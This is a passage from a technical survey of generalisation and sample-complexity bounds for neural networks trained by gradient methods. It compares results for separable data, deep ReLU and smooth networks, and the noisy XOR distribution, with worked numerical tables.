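If a fixed classifier errs with probability p, its error rate on n examples fluctuates by about √(p(1−p)/n), or roughly √(p/n) when p is small. This is of order 1/√n for a classifier that errs half the time, but smaller when errors are rare. On 10,000 examples, the fluctuation is 0.5 percentage points for p = 1/2 and 0.1 for p = 1%. About 1/ε examples are enough to measure a small error rate ε to within ε.

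Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proved a version of this for whole classes of functions in 2010. For a smooth, non-negative loss, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most of order

√(training loss) · R + R²,

plus similar terms with 1/√n in place of R, and up to logarithms. The reason is that a smooth function that never goes below zero has to be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero. If L bounds its second derivative, its slope is at most √(2L) times the square root of its value. On examples that the network already fits well, differences between the networks in the class therefore hardly affect the loss.

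Once training reduces the loss to R² or below, the test loss is also of order R². With R of order 1/(γ²√n), the test loss is of order 1/(γ⁴n), which gives n of order 1/(γ⁴ε). Ji and Telgarsky base their remark that about ε^-1 examples suffice on this argument, but they do not carry it out and leave a clean analysis as an open question.

The improvement depends on the training loss getting close to zero without the class becoming much larger. If label noise keeps the loss at 0.2, the term √0.2 · R dominates and the gap again shrinks only like 1/√n.

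### Separating the pairs that can switch

Lei and colleagues combine the bound for small losses with a better estimate of R. In every network in their class, no hidden unit moves further than C*/√m, and the weights as a whole stay within √C* of the reference network W*, where C* is of order (ln T)²/γ² for separable data. Both limits come from their training theorem. W* must not depend on the training examples, or the class would depend on them too. The margin assumption therefore has to hold for the whole distribution, so that the separator v, and with it W*, is the same for every sample.

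If the network were linear in its weights, the limit on the total distance would immediately give R ≤ √(C*/n). Because ReLU units can switch on or off, Lei and colleagues check, for every hidden unit r and example x_i, whether w_r · x_i starts within C*/√m of zero.

If it does, the unit might switch on that example. The proof then treats each unit separately, as Ji and Telgarsky do, but only for the pairs that might switch. These are a share of about C*/√m of all pairs, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the share. They contribute

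(C*/√n) · √(C*/√m) = C*^(3/2) / (m^(1/4) √n).

In all other pairs, the unit stays in its initial state throughout training, so its output on that example is exactly linear in the weights. The argument for linear functions then applies with B = √C*, and these pairs contribute √(C*/n). The proof must sort pairs rather than units because a unit can be close to changing state for one example and far from it for another.

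The contribution from pairs that might switch is at most √(C*/n) if the width m is at least C*^4. The training theorem already requires a width of this order, so the smaller sample size does not require a wider network. The complexity R is then of order 1/(γ√n) instead of 1/(γ²√n).

When ηT = n, the resulting theorem bounds the test loss, averaged over all steps, by order 1/(γ²n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Reaching an average classification error of ε therefore requires n of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithms. The learner can also use the network with the lowest training loss from the run, because the bound on the gap between training and test loss holds for the whole class at once.

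The two improvements are independent of each other, as the sample sizes without logarithms show.

| Bound on the gap | Each hidden unit bounded separately | Total distance bounded |
|---|---|---|
| General, of order R | γ^-4 ε^-2 | γ^-2 ε^-2 |
| For small losses, of order R² | γ^-4 ε^-1 | γ^-2 ε^-1 |

Lei and colleagues do not state the entry at the top right, but it follows from their estimate of R.

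Logarithms matter more here than in most of the other bounds. The bound for small losses multiplies R² by ln³ n, and C* contributes another factor of ln² T. When n = T = 10^6, the product of these five logarithms is about 500,000.

The theorem also covers data that no network separates, but it is much weaker there. C* contains the term 3ηT times the loss of the reference network. If that loss is a fixed positive number and ηT = n, then C* grows in proportion to n, and the required width grows in proportion to n^4. The bound on the test loss also stops shrinking once it reaches a multiple of the reference network's loss.

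### Leaving out one example

Taheri and Thrampoulidis reached the rate 1/(γ²n) earlier, for smooth activations, without bounding the complexity of any function class. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained weights change if one example is missing from the training set. Example i is new data for a network trained without it, so if leaving it out hardly changes the weights, the loss on example i must be close to the loss on a new example. The expected gap between test and training loss is therefore at most a constant times the average distance between the weights trained with and without one example.

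Imagine two training runs side by side, one of which lacks example i. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and the activation has slope at most 1. In each step, the distance between the two sets of weights changes in two ways:

- The extra example moves the weights in one run by at most η/n times the loss on that example.
- The gradients of the other examples can push the two sets of weights apart.

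For a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, the second effect is absent. For the network, self-bounded weak convexity limits it to a factor of at most

1 + (2ηK₂/√m) · (the larger of the two training losses)

per step. The product of these factors over the whole run is at most the exponential of the sum of the second terms. But the sum of η times the training loss is only of order (2C + ln T)²/γ², where C again bounds the initial output. The width condition makes √m at least that large, so the product stays below a constant.

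Only the direct effect of the extra example remains. Averaged over all n choices of the missing example, it adds up to η/n times the sum of the training losses, which is of order (2C + ln T)²/(γ²n). With constants, the expected gap is at most

24(2C + ln T)² / (γ²n).

Having the loss itself in the factor per step affects how wide the network must be. Earlier stability analyses used only the bound |ℓ′| ≤ 1. The product of these factors is then as large as exp(ηTK₂/√m), and keeping it bounded requires a width of order T².

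The argument does not apply to ReLU networks. Two ReLU networks can have almost identical weights and still differ in which units are active on an example. Their gradients then differ by a fixed amount, however close the weights are, so a single gradient step can move the weights apart.

The bound also holds only for the average over training sets. Markov's inequality turns it into a guarantee for a single training set, but to be 99% sure of an error below 1% this way, we need an expected error of 0.01%, which takes more than 100 times as many examples as an expected error of 1%. The bound by Lei and colleagues depends on the failure probability δ only through ln(1/δ).

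The power ε^-1 also depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. For a loss that falls like u^-p in the output u, Taheri and Thrampoulidis bound the gap between test and training loss after T steps on n examples by a term of order T^(2/p)/n. The training loss falls like T^(2/p−1), so reaching a test loss of ε takes about ε^(-p/(p−2)) steps and about as many examples. This is ε^-2 for p = 4, while for p = 2 the bound on the training loss does not shrink as T grows.

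### Using each example once

Ji and Telgarsky had already shown that on the order of 1/(γ²ε) examples suffice for ReLU networks trained with one-pass SGD, in the same paper that gives 1/(γ⁴ε²) for full-batch gradient descent. SGD is easier to analyze because the weights W_i depend only on earlier examples, so −ℓ′ on the next example is an unbiased estimate of the surrogate error Q(W_i) on new data. The proof therefore doesn't have to bound the complexity of a class of networks.

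Let Q_i be the value of −ℓ′ on example i just before the network trains on it. Each difference Q(W_i) − Q_i has mean zero given the past, which makes the running sum of these differences a martingale, like the winnings in a fair game. As Q_i lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most Q_i itself, and the variance of the difference is at most Q(W_i). Bernstein's inequality for martingales takes this variance into account. With probability at least 1 − δ,

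Σ (Q(W_i) − Q_i) ≤ (e − 2) · Σ Q(W_i) + ln(1/δ).

Since e − 2 is about 0.72, we can move this part of the sum to the left-hand side and get

Σ Q(W_i) ≤ 4 · Σ Q_i + 4 ln(1/δ).

The optimisation argument for gradient descent also works for SGD, and it keeps the average of Q_i below ε after 2λ²/(ηε) steps. Each step uses one example, so n is of order 1/(γ²ε). An inequality that ignored the variance would add a term of order √n to the sum of the Q_i, and so 1/√n to the average, which would raise the requirement to at least order ε^-2 examples. Accounting for the variance avoids this, as it does in the bound for small losses, but the proof here takes only a few lines.

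The guarantee bounds the average error of the n networks produced during training, not the error of the last one. A learner can pick one of these networks at random, which gives an expected error of at most ε, or use additional examples to find one with low error.

This argument does not apply to full-batch gradient descent because, after the first step, the weights depend on every example. Gradient descent reuses the data, but in these bounds it still needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples, the same as SGD. It also computes more gradients, about n² when T is of order n, compared with n for SGD.

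The next table gives the number of examples each bound requires for an error of 1%, with γ = 0.2, η = 1 and, where it applies, δ = 0.01.

| Analysis | Order, without logarithms | Examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | γ^-4 ε^-2 | 560 billion | high probability |
| Lei and colleagues | γ^-2 ε^-1 | 44 billion | high probability |
| Ji and Telgarsky, SGD | γ^-2 ε^-1 | 150 million | high probability, average over steps |
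| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | γ^-2 ε^-1 | 57 million | expectation, smooth activation |

The figure for Lei and colleagues includes only the leading term, with its unstated constant set to 1. The figure for Taheri and Thrampoulidis assumes T = n, an initial output of at most 1 and an activation with slope at most 1. Based on the powers alone, the bound by Lei and colleagues would require 2,500 times fewer examples than the bound in the first row, but logarithms and constants reduce this factor to about 13. Logarithms and constants are also why three bounds of the same order differ by a factor of several hundred.

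### Why the order cannot improve further

Lei and colleagues call the rate 1/(γ²n) optimal up to logarithms, citing work by Shamir (2021) and by Schliserman and Koren on linear classifiers trained by gradient methods on separable data. Taheri and Thrampoulidis likewise describe Shamir's test error bound for linear logistic regression, of order ln² T/(γ²T) + ln² T/(γ²n), as optimal in n and T up to logarithms.

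A standard construction gives a lower bound on the number of examples any learning algorithm needs, and it carries over to the assumption used here. A bound for linear classifiers alone would not rule out networks learning from fewer examples. The construction uses N inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, each labeled by a coin flip. Whatever the labels are, the vector Σ y_i x_i/√N has length 1 and separates the classes with margin 1/√N. One input occurs with probability 1 − 4ε, and the other N − 1 share the remaining probability equally.

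After n examples, any given rare input is missing from the sample with probability at least 1 − 4εn/(N − 1), which is at least 1/2 when n ≤ (N − 1)/(8ε). The sample contains no information about the label of a missing input, so every learner gets it wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least 4ε · 1/2 · 1/2 = ε.

Linear separation with margin 1/√N implies separation by neural tangent features with margin at least 1/(2√N). Setting γ = 1/(2√N) gives N = 1/(4γ²), so about 1/(32γ²ε) examples are necessary in the worst case. This bound does not depend on the width, the activation or the training algorithm, and it also holds for networks whose weights move far from their starting point. Improving on the order 1/(γ²ε) would require a stronger assumption than the margin, although particular distributions with the same margin may need far fewer examples.

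The construction needs at least N input dimensions, and its constant is small. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, it has six inputs and shows only that 62 examples are not enough, whereas the smallest number in the table is 57 million.

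## How the requirements grow with depth

The bounds so far are for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, which feed each hidden layer's outputs into the next, the requirements also depend on the number of layers, L. The width m is the number of units in each hidden layer. Chen and colleagues include the output layer in L, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. The later papers count only hidden layers.

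### Why the two-layer proof does not extend

The proof by Ji and Telgarsky relies on homogeneity of degree one: doubling the hidden weights doubles the output. If gradient descent trains L layers, multiplying all their weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, and it follows that

⟨∇f(x; W_t), W_t⟩ = L · f(x; W_t).

At the reference point W̄, the first-order expansion around the current weights W_t is then

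f(x; W_t) + ⟨∇f(x; W_t), W̄ − W_t⟩ = ⟨∇f(x; W_t), W̄⟩ − (L − 1) · f(x; W_t).

With one trained layer, the last term is zero, and the rest depends on W_t only through which units are active. With several trained layers, the last term has the wrong sign and grows as the network fits the data better. The gradient for one layer also contains the weights of the other layers, so the features can change even when the activation pattern is stable.

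### A linearisation error that multiplies the loss

Chen and colleagues do not use homogeneity. Their reference point W* is the best linear model on the tangent features at initialization, with each layer within R/√m of its initial value. For data with margin γ, R is again of order 1/γ, up to logarithms of n, 1/δ and 1/ε.

Let e be the largest linearisation error on any training example, for weights near the start. Replacing the network by its initial linear model changes the output at W* by at most 2e. In the gradient of the loss, this error appears multiplied by −ℓ′, which never exceeds the loss itself. So

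⟨∇loss(W_t), W_t − W*⟩ ≥ (1 − 2e) · loss(W_t) − (loss of the linear model at W*).

An error e ≤ 1/8 is enough here, however small ε is. If we used only the bound −ℓ′ ≤ 1, the error would be added to the loss and have to be below ε, as in Cao and Gu's SGD proof. The later two-layer proofs by Taheri and Thrampoulidis and by Lei and colleagues use the same technique as this proof. If the linear model reaches a loss of ε, about L²R²/ε steps with a step size of order 1/(Lm) bring the training loss down to 3ε.

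To find the width, let τ be the distance that any one layer may move. All L layers together move at most about √L · R/√m, and the proof allows for a single layer moving that far, so τ is √L · R/√m. A lemma from Cao and Gu's SGD paper bounds the linearisation error, up to logarithms, by

e ≈ L³ τ^(4/3) √m = L^(11/3) R^(4/3) m^(-1/6).

Keeping this below a constant requires m of order R^8 L^22. Requiring e to be at most 1/8 rather than 1 multiplies the width by 8^6, or about 260,000, a factor the asymptotic notation omits. Since R is proportional to 1/γ, the required width again scales as γ^-8.

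When the only assumption is that inputs with different labels are a fixed distance apart, Chen and colleagues require a width of n^12 L^22. An earlier result they cite has a lower power of L, at n^14 L^16, and so requires less width for networks with more than about n^(1/3) layers.

### The exponential factor in the sample size

For full-batch gradient descent, Chen and colleagues bound the test error by twice the training loss plus a sampling term. Up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√n, it is the smaller of

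4^L L² R √(m/n) and L^(3/2) R/√n + L^(11/3) R^(4/3)/m^(1/6).

The last term in the second expression is again the linearisation error, but here it is added to the error, and it is a constant at the width that training requires. Reducing it below ε requires a width of L^22 R^8 ε^-6, which becomes Cao and Gu's ε^-14 when R = 1/ε, the distance in their gradient descent proof. But the number of examples required is only L³R²ε^-2.

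At polylogarithmic width, only the first expression helps. It requires

n = 16^L L^4 R² m/ε² = 16^L L^26 R^10/ε²

when m is R^8 L^22. The paper's table gives this as Õ(ε^-2) · e^O(L) and treats the margin as a constant, so it leaves out a factor of γ^-10.

The factor 4^L arises because the complexity bound multiplies the largest stretch possible at each layer, as if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A random layer followed by a ReLU leaves the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged, but a square matrix of such weights can stretch a vector almost threefold.

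One-pass SGD again needs no complexity bound, so it avoids the problem. The expected error is at most

8L²R²/n + 8 log(2/δ)/n + 24 × (loss of the linear model),

so about L²R²/ε examples suffice, at a width that is still polynomial in L. Cao and Gu's results have the same pattern: Chen and colleagues list factors exponential in L for their gradient descent theorem and polynomial ones for SGD. The exponential factor therefore comes from the generalisation argument and does not show that deep networks need that many examples.

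### Smooth activations

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the stability analysis of Taheri and Thrampoulidis to networks with L hidden layers, with all layers trained, including the output layer. In the two-layer analysis, the second derivative of the network output was at most of order 1/√m everywhere. In a deep network, the bound becomes β_L ρ^(3L)/√m, where ρ is the distance from the starting point and β_L is exponential in L.

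As before, this bound times the squared distance has to stay below a constant, so √m must be at least of order β_L ρ^(3L+2). With constants, the theorem requires

m ≥ 4β_L² (6ρ)^(6L+4),

where ρ is now the distance from the start to a good solution. On data with margin γ, that distance is of order (log T)/γ if the initial output is bounded.

Li and colleagues correctly list this width as γ^-(6L+4). The table in the original paper gives a polynomial in log(n)/γ, which is also correct for any fixed L, but the polynomial's degree is 16 for two hidden layers and 64 for ten. The tilde in Li and colleagues' entry also hides a large factor, because the logarithm is raised to the same power, 6L+4. With log T = 10, or about 22,000 steps, this factor is 10^64 for ten hidden layers.

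The expected test loss is of order e^O(L)/(γ²n) after about n steps. Taheri and colleagues get the exponential factor from a bound on the gradient of the initial network, G ≤ √(L+1) · c^L, where c is again the largest factor by which a random layer stretches its input, about 2 in their scaling. The gap between test and training loss is of order ρ²G²/n. The step size must also be below about 1/G², so the number of steps contains the same exponential factor. Their table omits this factor from the training loss.

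Another form of their bound has no explicit depth factor. It says the expected gap is at most 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps, which can be computed during training. This bound came close to the measured gap in their experiments on small image datasets, which used two hidden layers of softplus units. The experiments do not test the full theorem, because at a width of 500, even with β_L = 1, the width condition holds only if a good solution lies within 0.23 of the starting point. The paper notes that this condition is generally infeasible to verify.

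The dependence on depth is worse when labels are noisy. Gradient descent approaches the best achievable test loss at a rate of 1/√n, but the theorem requires a width of β_L² n^(3L+3), which is at least n^9 for two hidden layers and n^33 for ten.

### Polynomial dependence for deep ReLU networks

Li and colleagues return to ReLU networks and full-batch gradient descent. Their training theorem reduces the required width's dependence on depth from the L^22 of Chen and colleagues to L^16. A sharper estimate of the linearisation error removes a factor of L^(1/3), and a bound on the total movement of order 1/γ instead of √L/γ removes another L^(2/3). Both factors enter the width with the sixth power, so together they reduce it by a factor of L^6.

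For new data, their Theorem 3 bounds the test loss, averaged over training, by

L^4 (1 + γL²)/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. The bound for small losses needs two ingredients here, and earlier estimates of both were exponential in L.

The first is the Rademacher complexity. Li and colleagues show that a product of random ReLU layers stretches any vector by a factor of at most about L, up to logarithms. For vectors with few nonzero entries, each layer changes the squared length by a factor of at most 1 + C/L, so the total change over L layers is at most a constant factor. Any other vector splits into about L² log m sparse pieces, and adding these up increases the bound by the square root of their number, which gives the factor of L. With L trained layers, the complexity is of order L²R/√n, where R is the distance to the reference network.

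The second ingredient is a bound on the loss for every possible input, including inputs outside the training set. A layer-by-layer estimate gives a change in the output of order C^L R. Li and colleagues use a covering argument instead:

- For any N fixed inputs, the output changes by at most about L²R during training, provided the width is at least of order L^10 R² log N.
- They choose the N inputs so densely that every point on the unit sphere is within 1/(C^L √m) of one of them. The network might magnify this gap by C^L, but the result is still only 1/√m.
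- This takes up to (1 + 2C^L √m)^d inputs, where d is the input dimension. That number is exponential in L, but only its logarithm, of order d(L + log m), enters the width.

The required width includes an extra factor of d, the input dimension, which is not needed for training alone. Theorem 3 requires a width of L^16 d/γ^8 up to logarithmic factors, but the paper's table omits the d and gives L^16/γ^8. For images with 1,000 pixels, the table understates the required width by a factor of 1,000.

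The two versions of the paper also state different bounds on the test loss. The arXiv version gives L^4(1 + γL²)/(γ²n). The conference proceedings version gives L^6/(γ²n), but still derives the arXiv bound in its appendix. The two bounds are compatible because γ is bounded by a constant, so 1 + γL² is at most of order L². The arXiv bound is sharper when the margin is small.

More seriously, the proof of the complexity bound seems to have a gap in both versions. It expresses the change in output on each example using a matrix that depends on which units are active on that example, but then sums over the examples as if this matrix were the same for all of them. The bound may still be true. One repair is to use each example's initial activation pattern and treat the units that switch as an error, which is L^(8/3) R^(4/3)/m^(1/6) by the paper's own estimates. This error does not shrink with n,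 so keeping it below L²R/√n requires a width of order n³L^4R². The repair preserves the rate of 1/(γ²n), but the width is no longer polylogarithmic in n. The gap does not affect the training theorem.

### Two layers against ten

The next table compares L = 2 with L = 10 for γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. It sets constants to 1 and omits logarithms. For Taheri and colleagues, it uses G² = (L+1) · 4^L, because a constant inside an exponent cannot be dropped. The last row uses the theorem by Li and colleagues as stated, without the factor d.

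| Analysis | Width, L = 2 | Width, L = 10 | Examples, L = 2 | Examples, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, gradient descent | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^21 | 10^49 |
| Chen and colleagues, SGD | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^27 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Taheri and colleagues | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^44 | 120,000 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^21 | 72,000 | 5 × 10^8 |

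None of these widths is practical, and a width polynomial in L still grows very quickly when the power is 16. The SGD bound requires the fewest examples at both depths, and its sample size grows only 25-fold between them.

The table holds the margin fixed, but the margin itself depends on depth. Li and colleagues initialise the last hidden layer in cancelling pairs, so only that layer has a nonzero gradient at the start. The separator therefore works with inputs that have passed through L − 1 random ReLU layers, each of which makes different inputs more alike. For two inputs at right angles with opposite labels, the angle in the limit of infinite width is about 71 degrees after one random layer and 31 degrees after nine. Their margin falls from 0.64 at L = 2 to 0.38 at L = 10, which multiplies γ^-8 by almost 60. Other data may behave differently, and Taheri and colleagues leave open whether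 an added layer can reduce the number of examples or steps.

### The "deep" column in the 2020 table

The 2020 comparison gives exponents for two layers even for the results marked "yes" in its "Deep" column, so it leaves out factors such as L^22 and 16^L. These exponents may also be larger than a two-layer network needs, because they come from proofs that cover every depth. The clearest case is Cao and Gu's ε^-14, which a two-layer argument reduces to ε^-2.

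Chen and colleagues have the same entries in that table as Ji and Telgarsky, but their required width includes a factor of log(1/ε)^8 instead of log(1/ε)^2. At ε = 0.01, these factors are about 200,000 and 21. For gradient descent at the smallest width they allow, their required sample size includes a factor of γ^-10 instead of γ^-4, which is about 16,000 times larger at γ = 0.2.

With smooth activations, a theorem for deep networks also requires more width than a two-layer analysis when both are applied to one hidden layer. The deep-network theorem by Taheri and colleagues requires a width of order γ^-10, whereas the earlier two-layer analysis by Taheri and Thrampoulidis requires γ^-4. The deep-network theorem also covers a trained output layer, which may account for part of the difference.

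## Comparing the analyses on one distribution: noisy XOR

Most of the requirements so far are powers of the inverse margin 1/γ, and γ depends on the data. If we fix the distribution, we can work out γ and write every requirement as a power of the input dimension d. Several of the papers use the same test case, a high-dimensional version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem in which the label depends on only two coordinates of the input.

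### The distribution and its margin

Colin Wei and co-authors introduced the noisy 2-XOR distribution in 2018. With s = 1/√(d−1), the first two coordinates of an input are (s, 0) or (−s, 0) if the label is +1, and (0, s) or (0, −s) if it is −1. Each of the other d − 2 coordinates is s or −s. This gives 2^d equally likely points of length 1. The noise is in the d − 2 coordinates that don't affect the label, and every label is correct.

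No linear classifier can separate the classes. If we hold the irrelevant coordinates fixed, the two positive points have the same midpoint as the two negative ones, and a linear function would have to be both positive and negative there. Four ReLU units are enough, because

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|

has the correct sign on all 2^d points.

In another version of the problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1, up to a common scale, and the label is the product of two of them (possibly with a minus sign). Rotating the two relevant coordinates by 45 degrees turns one version into the other, except that the relevant part of the input is √2 times larger in the product version, which changes only constants.

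To show that neural tangent features separate the classes, Ji and Telgarsky choose a separator v(w) that depends only on the first two weights of a hidden unit. If |w₁| ≥ |w₂|, v(w) is the unit vector along the first axis with the sign of w₁. Otherwise it is the unit vector along the second axis with the opposite sign to w₂.

Take an input with x₁ = s, and compare two hidden units that differ only in the signs of w₁ and w₂. If |w₁| > |w₂|, one unit contributes s to the margin when it is active, and the other contributes −s. These contributions cancel unless exactly one unit is active, which requires x₁ to determine whether a unit is active. The probability of this is only about 1/√d, because the other coordinates usually determine it. Multiplying this probability by s, which is also about 1/√d, gives a margin of order 1/d.

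Ji and Telgarsky prove that the margin γ is at least 1/(60d). Evaluating the integral in their proof for large d gives about 0.225/d, which is 13 times larger. With this larger value, a width requirement of γ^-8 is smaller by a factor of about a billion.

The margin also depends on the activation. The derivatives of sigmoid and tanh are even, so without a constant input coordinate, any function linear in their first-layer tangent features changes sign between x and −x. Under XOR, x and −x have the same label, so the margin is zero. Adding a constant coordinate fixes this for sigmoid and tanh, and softplus does not have the problem. The rows for smooth activations in the next table assume either softplus or a constant input coordinate.

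### The general bounds in powers of d

For the table, we substitute a margin of order 1/d into the earlier theorems, hold the target error constant and omit logarithmic factors. Where a theorem depends on the network's initial output, we assume that output is bounded.

| Analysis | Activation | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | ReLU | d^8 | d^4 | d^2 |
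| Ji and Telgarsky, SGD | ReLU | d^8 | d^2 | d^2 |
| Chen and colleagues, gradient descent | ReLU | d^8 | d^10 | d^2 |
| Chen and colleagues, SGD | ReLU | d^8 | d^2 | d^2 |
| Nitanda and colleagues, β = 0 | smooth | d^2 | d^3 | d^2 |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | smooth | d^4 | d^2 | d^2 |
| Munteanu and colleagues, training only | ReLU | d^2 | – | d^2 |
| Lei and colleagues | ReLU | d^8 | d^2 | d^2 |
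| Li and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | d^9 | d^2 | d^2 |
| Taheri and colleagues, one hidden layer | smooth | d^10 | d^2 | d^2 |
| Telgarsky, SGD | ReLU, both layers | d^2 | d^2 | d^2 |

The two settings of Nitanda and colleagues share a row because they differ only in their powers of 1/ε. Cao and Gu, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues, do not state their assumptions in terms of this margin, so the table omits their results.

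The step counts all agree, and so do most of the sample sizes, but the widths range from d^2 to d^10. Since the data are the same, the differences in width come from the proofs, the activation and the initial weights. Taheri and colleagues' comparison for XOR does not show this range because it gives the width of the kernel-regime results, including theirs, only as polynomial in d.

The XOR corollary by Lei and colleagues is easy to misread because it gives a width condition of order d^4 but also refers back to an earlier condition, which is of order d^8 at this margin.

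Whether the required width is polylogarithmic in n depends on how n compares with d. Ji and Telgarsky describe the margin on these data as about 1/ln(n) because n can be as large as 2^d. That description is accurate if the training set contains a sizeable share of all possible points. With the d^2 examples that their SGD theorem requires, a width of d^8 is n^4, which is polynomial in n.

Li and Liang's theorem, which assumes that the data form tight clusters, gives a far larger width. Points with different labels can be as close as √2·s, and a cluster has to be much smaller than that, so every point is its own cluster. Each class then has 2^(d−1) clusters. The width in their proof grows with the 20th power of this number. For d = 10, that power is already 2^180.

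### Lower bounds in the linearised regime

Wei and co-authors also proved a lower bound, which Ji and Telgarsky report: any classifier based on the infinite-width NTK of both layers needs about d² examples. A rough explanation is that the kernel depends only on inner products, so it favours no direction and cannot single out the relevant product of two coordinates from about d²/2 such products.

The lower bound matches the d^2 in the table, so in this regime the sample size can be reduced by at most logarithmic factors. The lower bound also limits the margin to at most order 1/d because, as Telgarsky points out, the existing upper bounds would contradict it if the margin were of larger order.

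Much less is known about the required width. Ji and Telgarsky take four points that share their irrelevant coordinates and show that, for d ≥ 20 and a width of at most √(d−2)/4, the initial features fail to separate them with probability at least 1/2. A hidden unit is active on some of the four points and inactive on others only if |w₁| or |w₂| exceeds the absolute value of a sum of d − 2 independent Gaussian weights, which has probability below 2/√(d−2). If every unit is active on all four points or on none, the linear model on the tangent features misclassifies at least one point, for the same reason as in the lower bound by Munteanu and colleagues.

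Averaging over all such groups of four shows that the model's expected error is at least 1/8, however we train it. But for d = 1,000 the result only covers networks with up to seven hidden units. These results leave open the range between √d and d^2, the smallest upper bound in the table.

### Learning with about d examples

The lower bound of d^2 examples does not apply once the hidden weights turn towards the relevant coordinates, but it is not enough for the weights to move far. Telgarsky's SGD theorem also applies outside the linearised regime, but its bound is still d^2 because it depends on the margin of the initial tangent features.

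To get a better bound, Telgarsky uses the best margin that any two-layer ReLU network can achieve, which does not depend on the random initial weights. On the product version of XOR, this global margin is at least 1/√(8d), and the number of examples needed is of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. He proves that training reaches a quarter of the global margin, but only for a simplified network in which each hidden unit keeps its initial direction and gradient flow on the exponential loss trains two scalar factors per unit. Because the directions are fixed, some units must start close to each useful direction, which is very unlikely in high dimensions. The required width is therefore more than (128d)^(d/2), which is over 10^34 for d = 20. The theorem does not bound the training time.

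His experiments only partly support freezing the directions. With d = 20 and 64 examples, units turned less in a network of width 256 than in one of width 16. But the units that grew most also turned most, so the simplification is least accurate for the most important units.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) analyzes a much more ordinary setup. Minibatch SGD trains both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of at least d·polylog(d) examples at each step. The initial weights are small, and each output weight has the same size as its hidden weight vector. The paper proves that a width of polylog(d) and polylog(d) steps at the largest allowed step size are enough, for a total of d·polylog(d) examples.

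At first the network's output is close to zero, so the derivative of the loss is almost what it would be if the output were exactly zero, and the hidden units evolve nearly independently. Each unit's weight vector has a component along the direction useful for its output sign. In expectation, one step of size η multiplies this component by about 1 + 0.4η and shrinks the component along the other relevant direction.

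The growth has the same cause as the small margin in the linearised regime. A relevant coordinate influences the update only when it decides whether the unit is active, which at the start has probability of order 1/√d. The probability stays at that order in the linearised regime, but in Glasgow's analysis it rises as the unit turns, which makes the next update larger. If the growth rate stayed constant, the useful part's share would grow from 1/√d to a constant in about 1.25 ln(d)/η steps. This approximation fails near the end of the phase, where the proof needs a separate argument.

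In the second phase, the units that have turned grow faster than the others because a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the hidden weights, and vice versa. If the output weights were fixed, the units that have not turned might grow as fast, and Glasgow notes that the proof would then fail.

The theorem guarantees that the expected loss goes to zero as d grows, but it gives no rate in ε. It covers inputs with coordinates ±1, not Gaussian inputs. It also relies on fresh batches. For full-batch gradient descent, the usual method of showing that training gradients stay close to their expected values everywhere would need at least on the order of d^2 examples.

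Earlier results with about d examples made larger changes to the network or the algorithm. Glasgow lists methods by Bai and Lee and by a group led by Minshuo Chen, which alter both so that a quadratic approximation replaces the linear one. Another method, by Abbe and colleagues, uses knowledge of the coordinate axes. With that knowledge, a search through all d(d−1)/2 pairs of coordinates needs only a little over 2 log₂(d) examples, because each wrong pair agrees with about half of the labels. Glasgow therefore calls order d near-optimal only among algorithms that behave the same way when we rotate the inputs.

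### A quadratic activation

Taheri and colleagues reduce the width to a constant and the number of steps to log d. Their network has the activation z²/2, fixed output signs that add up to zero and an output scale of 1/m. They train it on the loss −y f(x) instead of the logistic loss, with a step size equal to the width m. One SGD step on a batch of n examples is then

w_r ← (I + a_r M) w_r, with M = (1/n) · Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

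In expectation, the two entries of M that link the relevant coordinates are 1 and all others are 0. For a unit with a positive output sign, a step therefore doubles the part of w_r along (1, 1), removes the part along (1, −1) and leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. For a negative sign, the two directions swap roles. This is a version of power iteration, the standard method for finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix.

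The useful part starts at about 1/√d and reaches √d after log₂(d) steps, while the combined length of the irrelevant weights stays at about 1. A finite batch of n examples adds random errors of overall size about √(d/n) to M, so a batch needs more than order d examples.

The activation suits the problem unusually well, since the label in this version is

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4,

and two quadratic units can represent it exactly. This makes the result hard to compare with the ReLU theorems.

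The logarithmic factors are also large, since each batch must contain at least d·log^14(d) examples. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the total number of examples over all steps falls below d^2 only when d exceeds about 10^27. The failure probability includes a term e^(−m/16), where m is the width. For any d, this term is 29% at a width of 20 and drops below 1% at a width of 74. In Taheri and colleagues' experiments, however, a width of 20 and batches of only 3d examples bring the error below 1%, and the number of steps grows roughly like log d.

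| Result | Trained weights | Width | Examples | Steps | Changes to the usual setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky, gradient flow | two scalars per ReLU unit | (128d)^(d/2) | d | no bound | fixed directions, exponential loss |
| Glasgow | both ReLU layers | polylog(d) | d·polylog(d) | polylog(d) | small balanced initial weights, large fresh batches |
| Taheri and colleagues | first layer, quadratic units | constant | d·log^15(d) | log d | loss −y f(x), step size m, large fresh batches |

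A narrow network can still need many examples. In a similar comparison, Telgarsky lists a two-phase method by Barak and colleagues that has constant width but needs d^4/ε² examples, more than the kernel methods do.

### An experiment on small XOR problems

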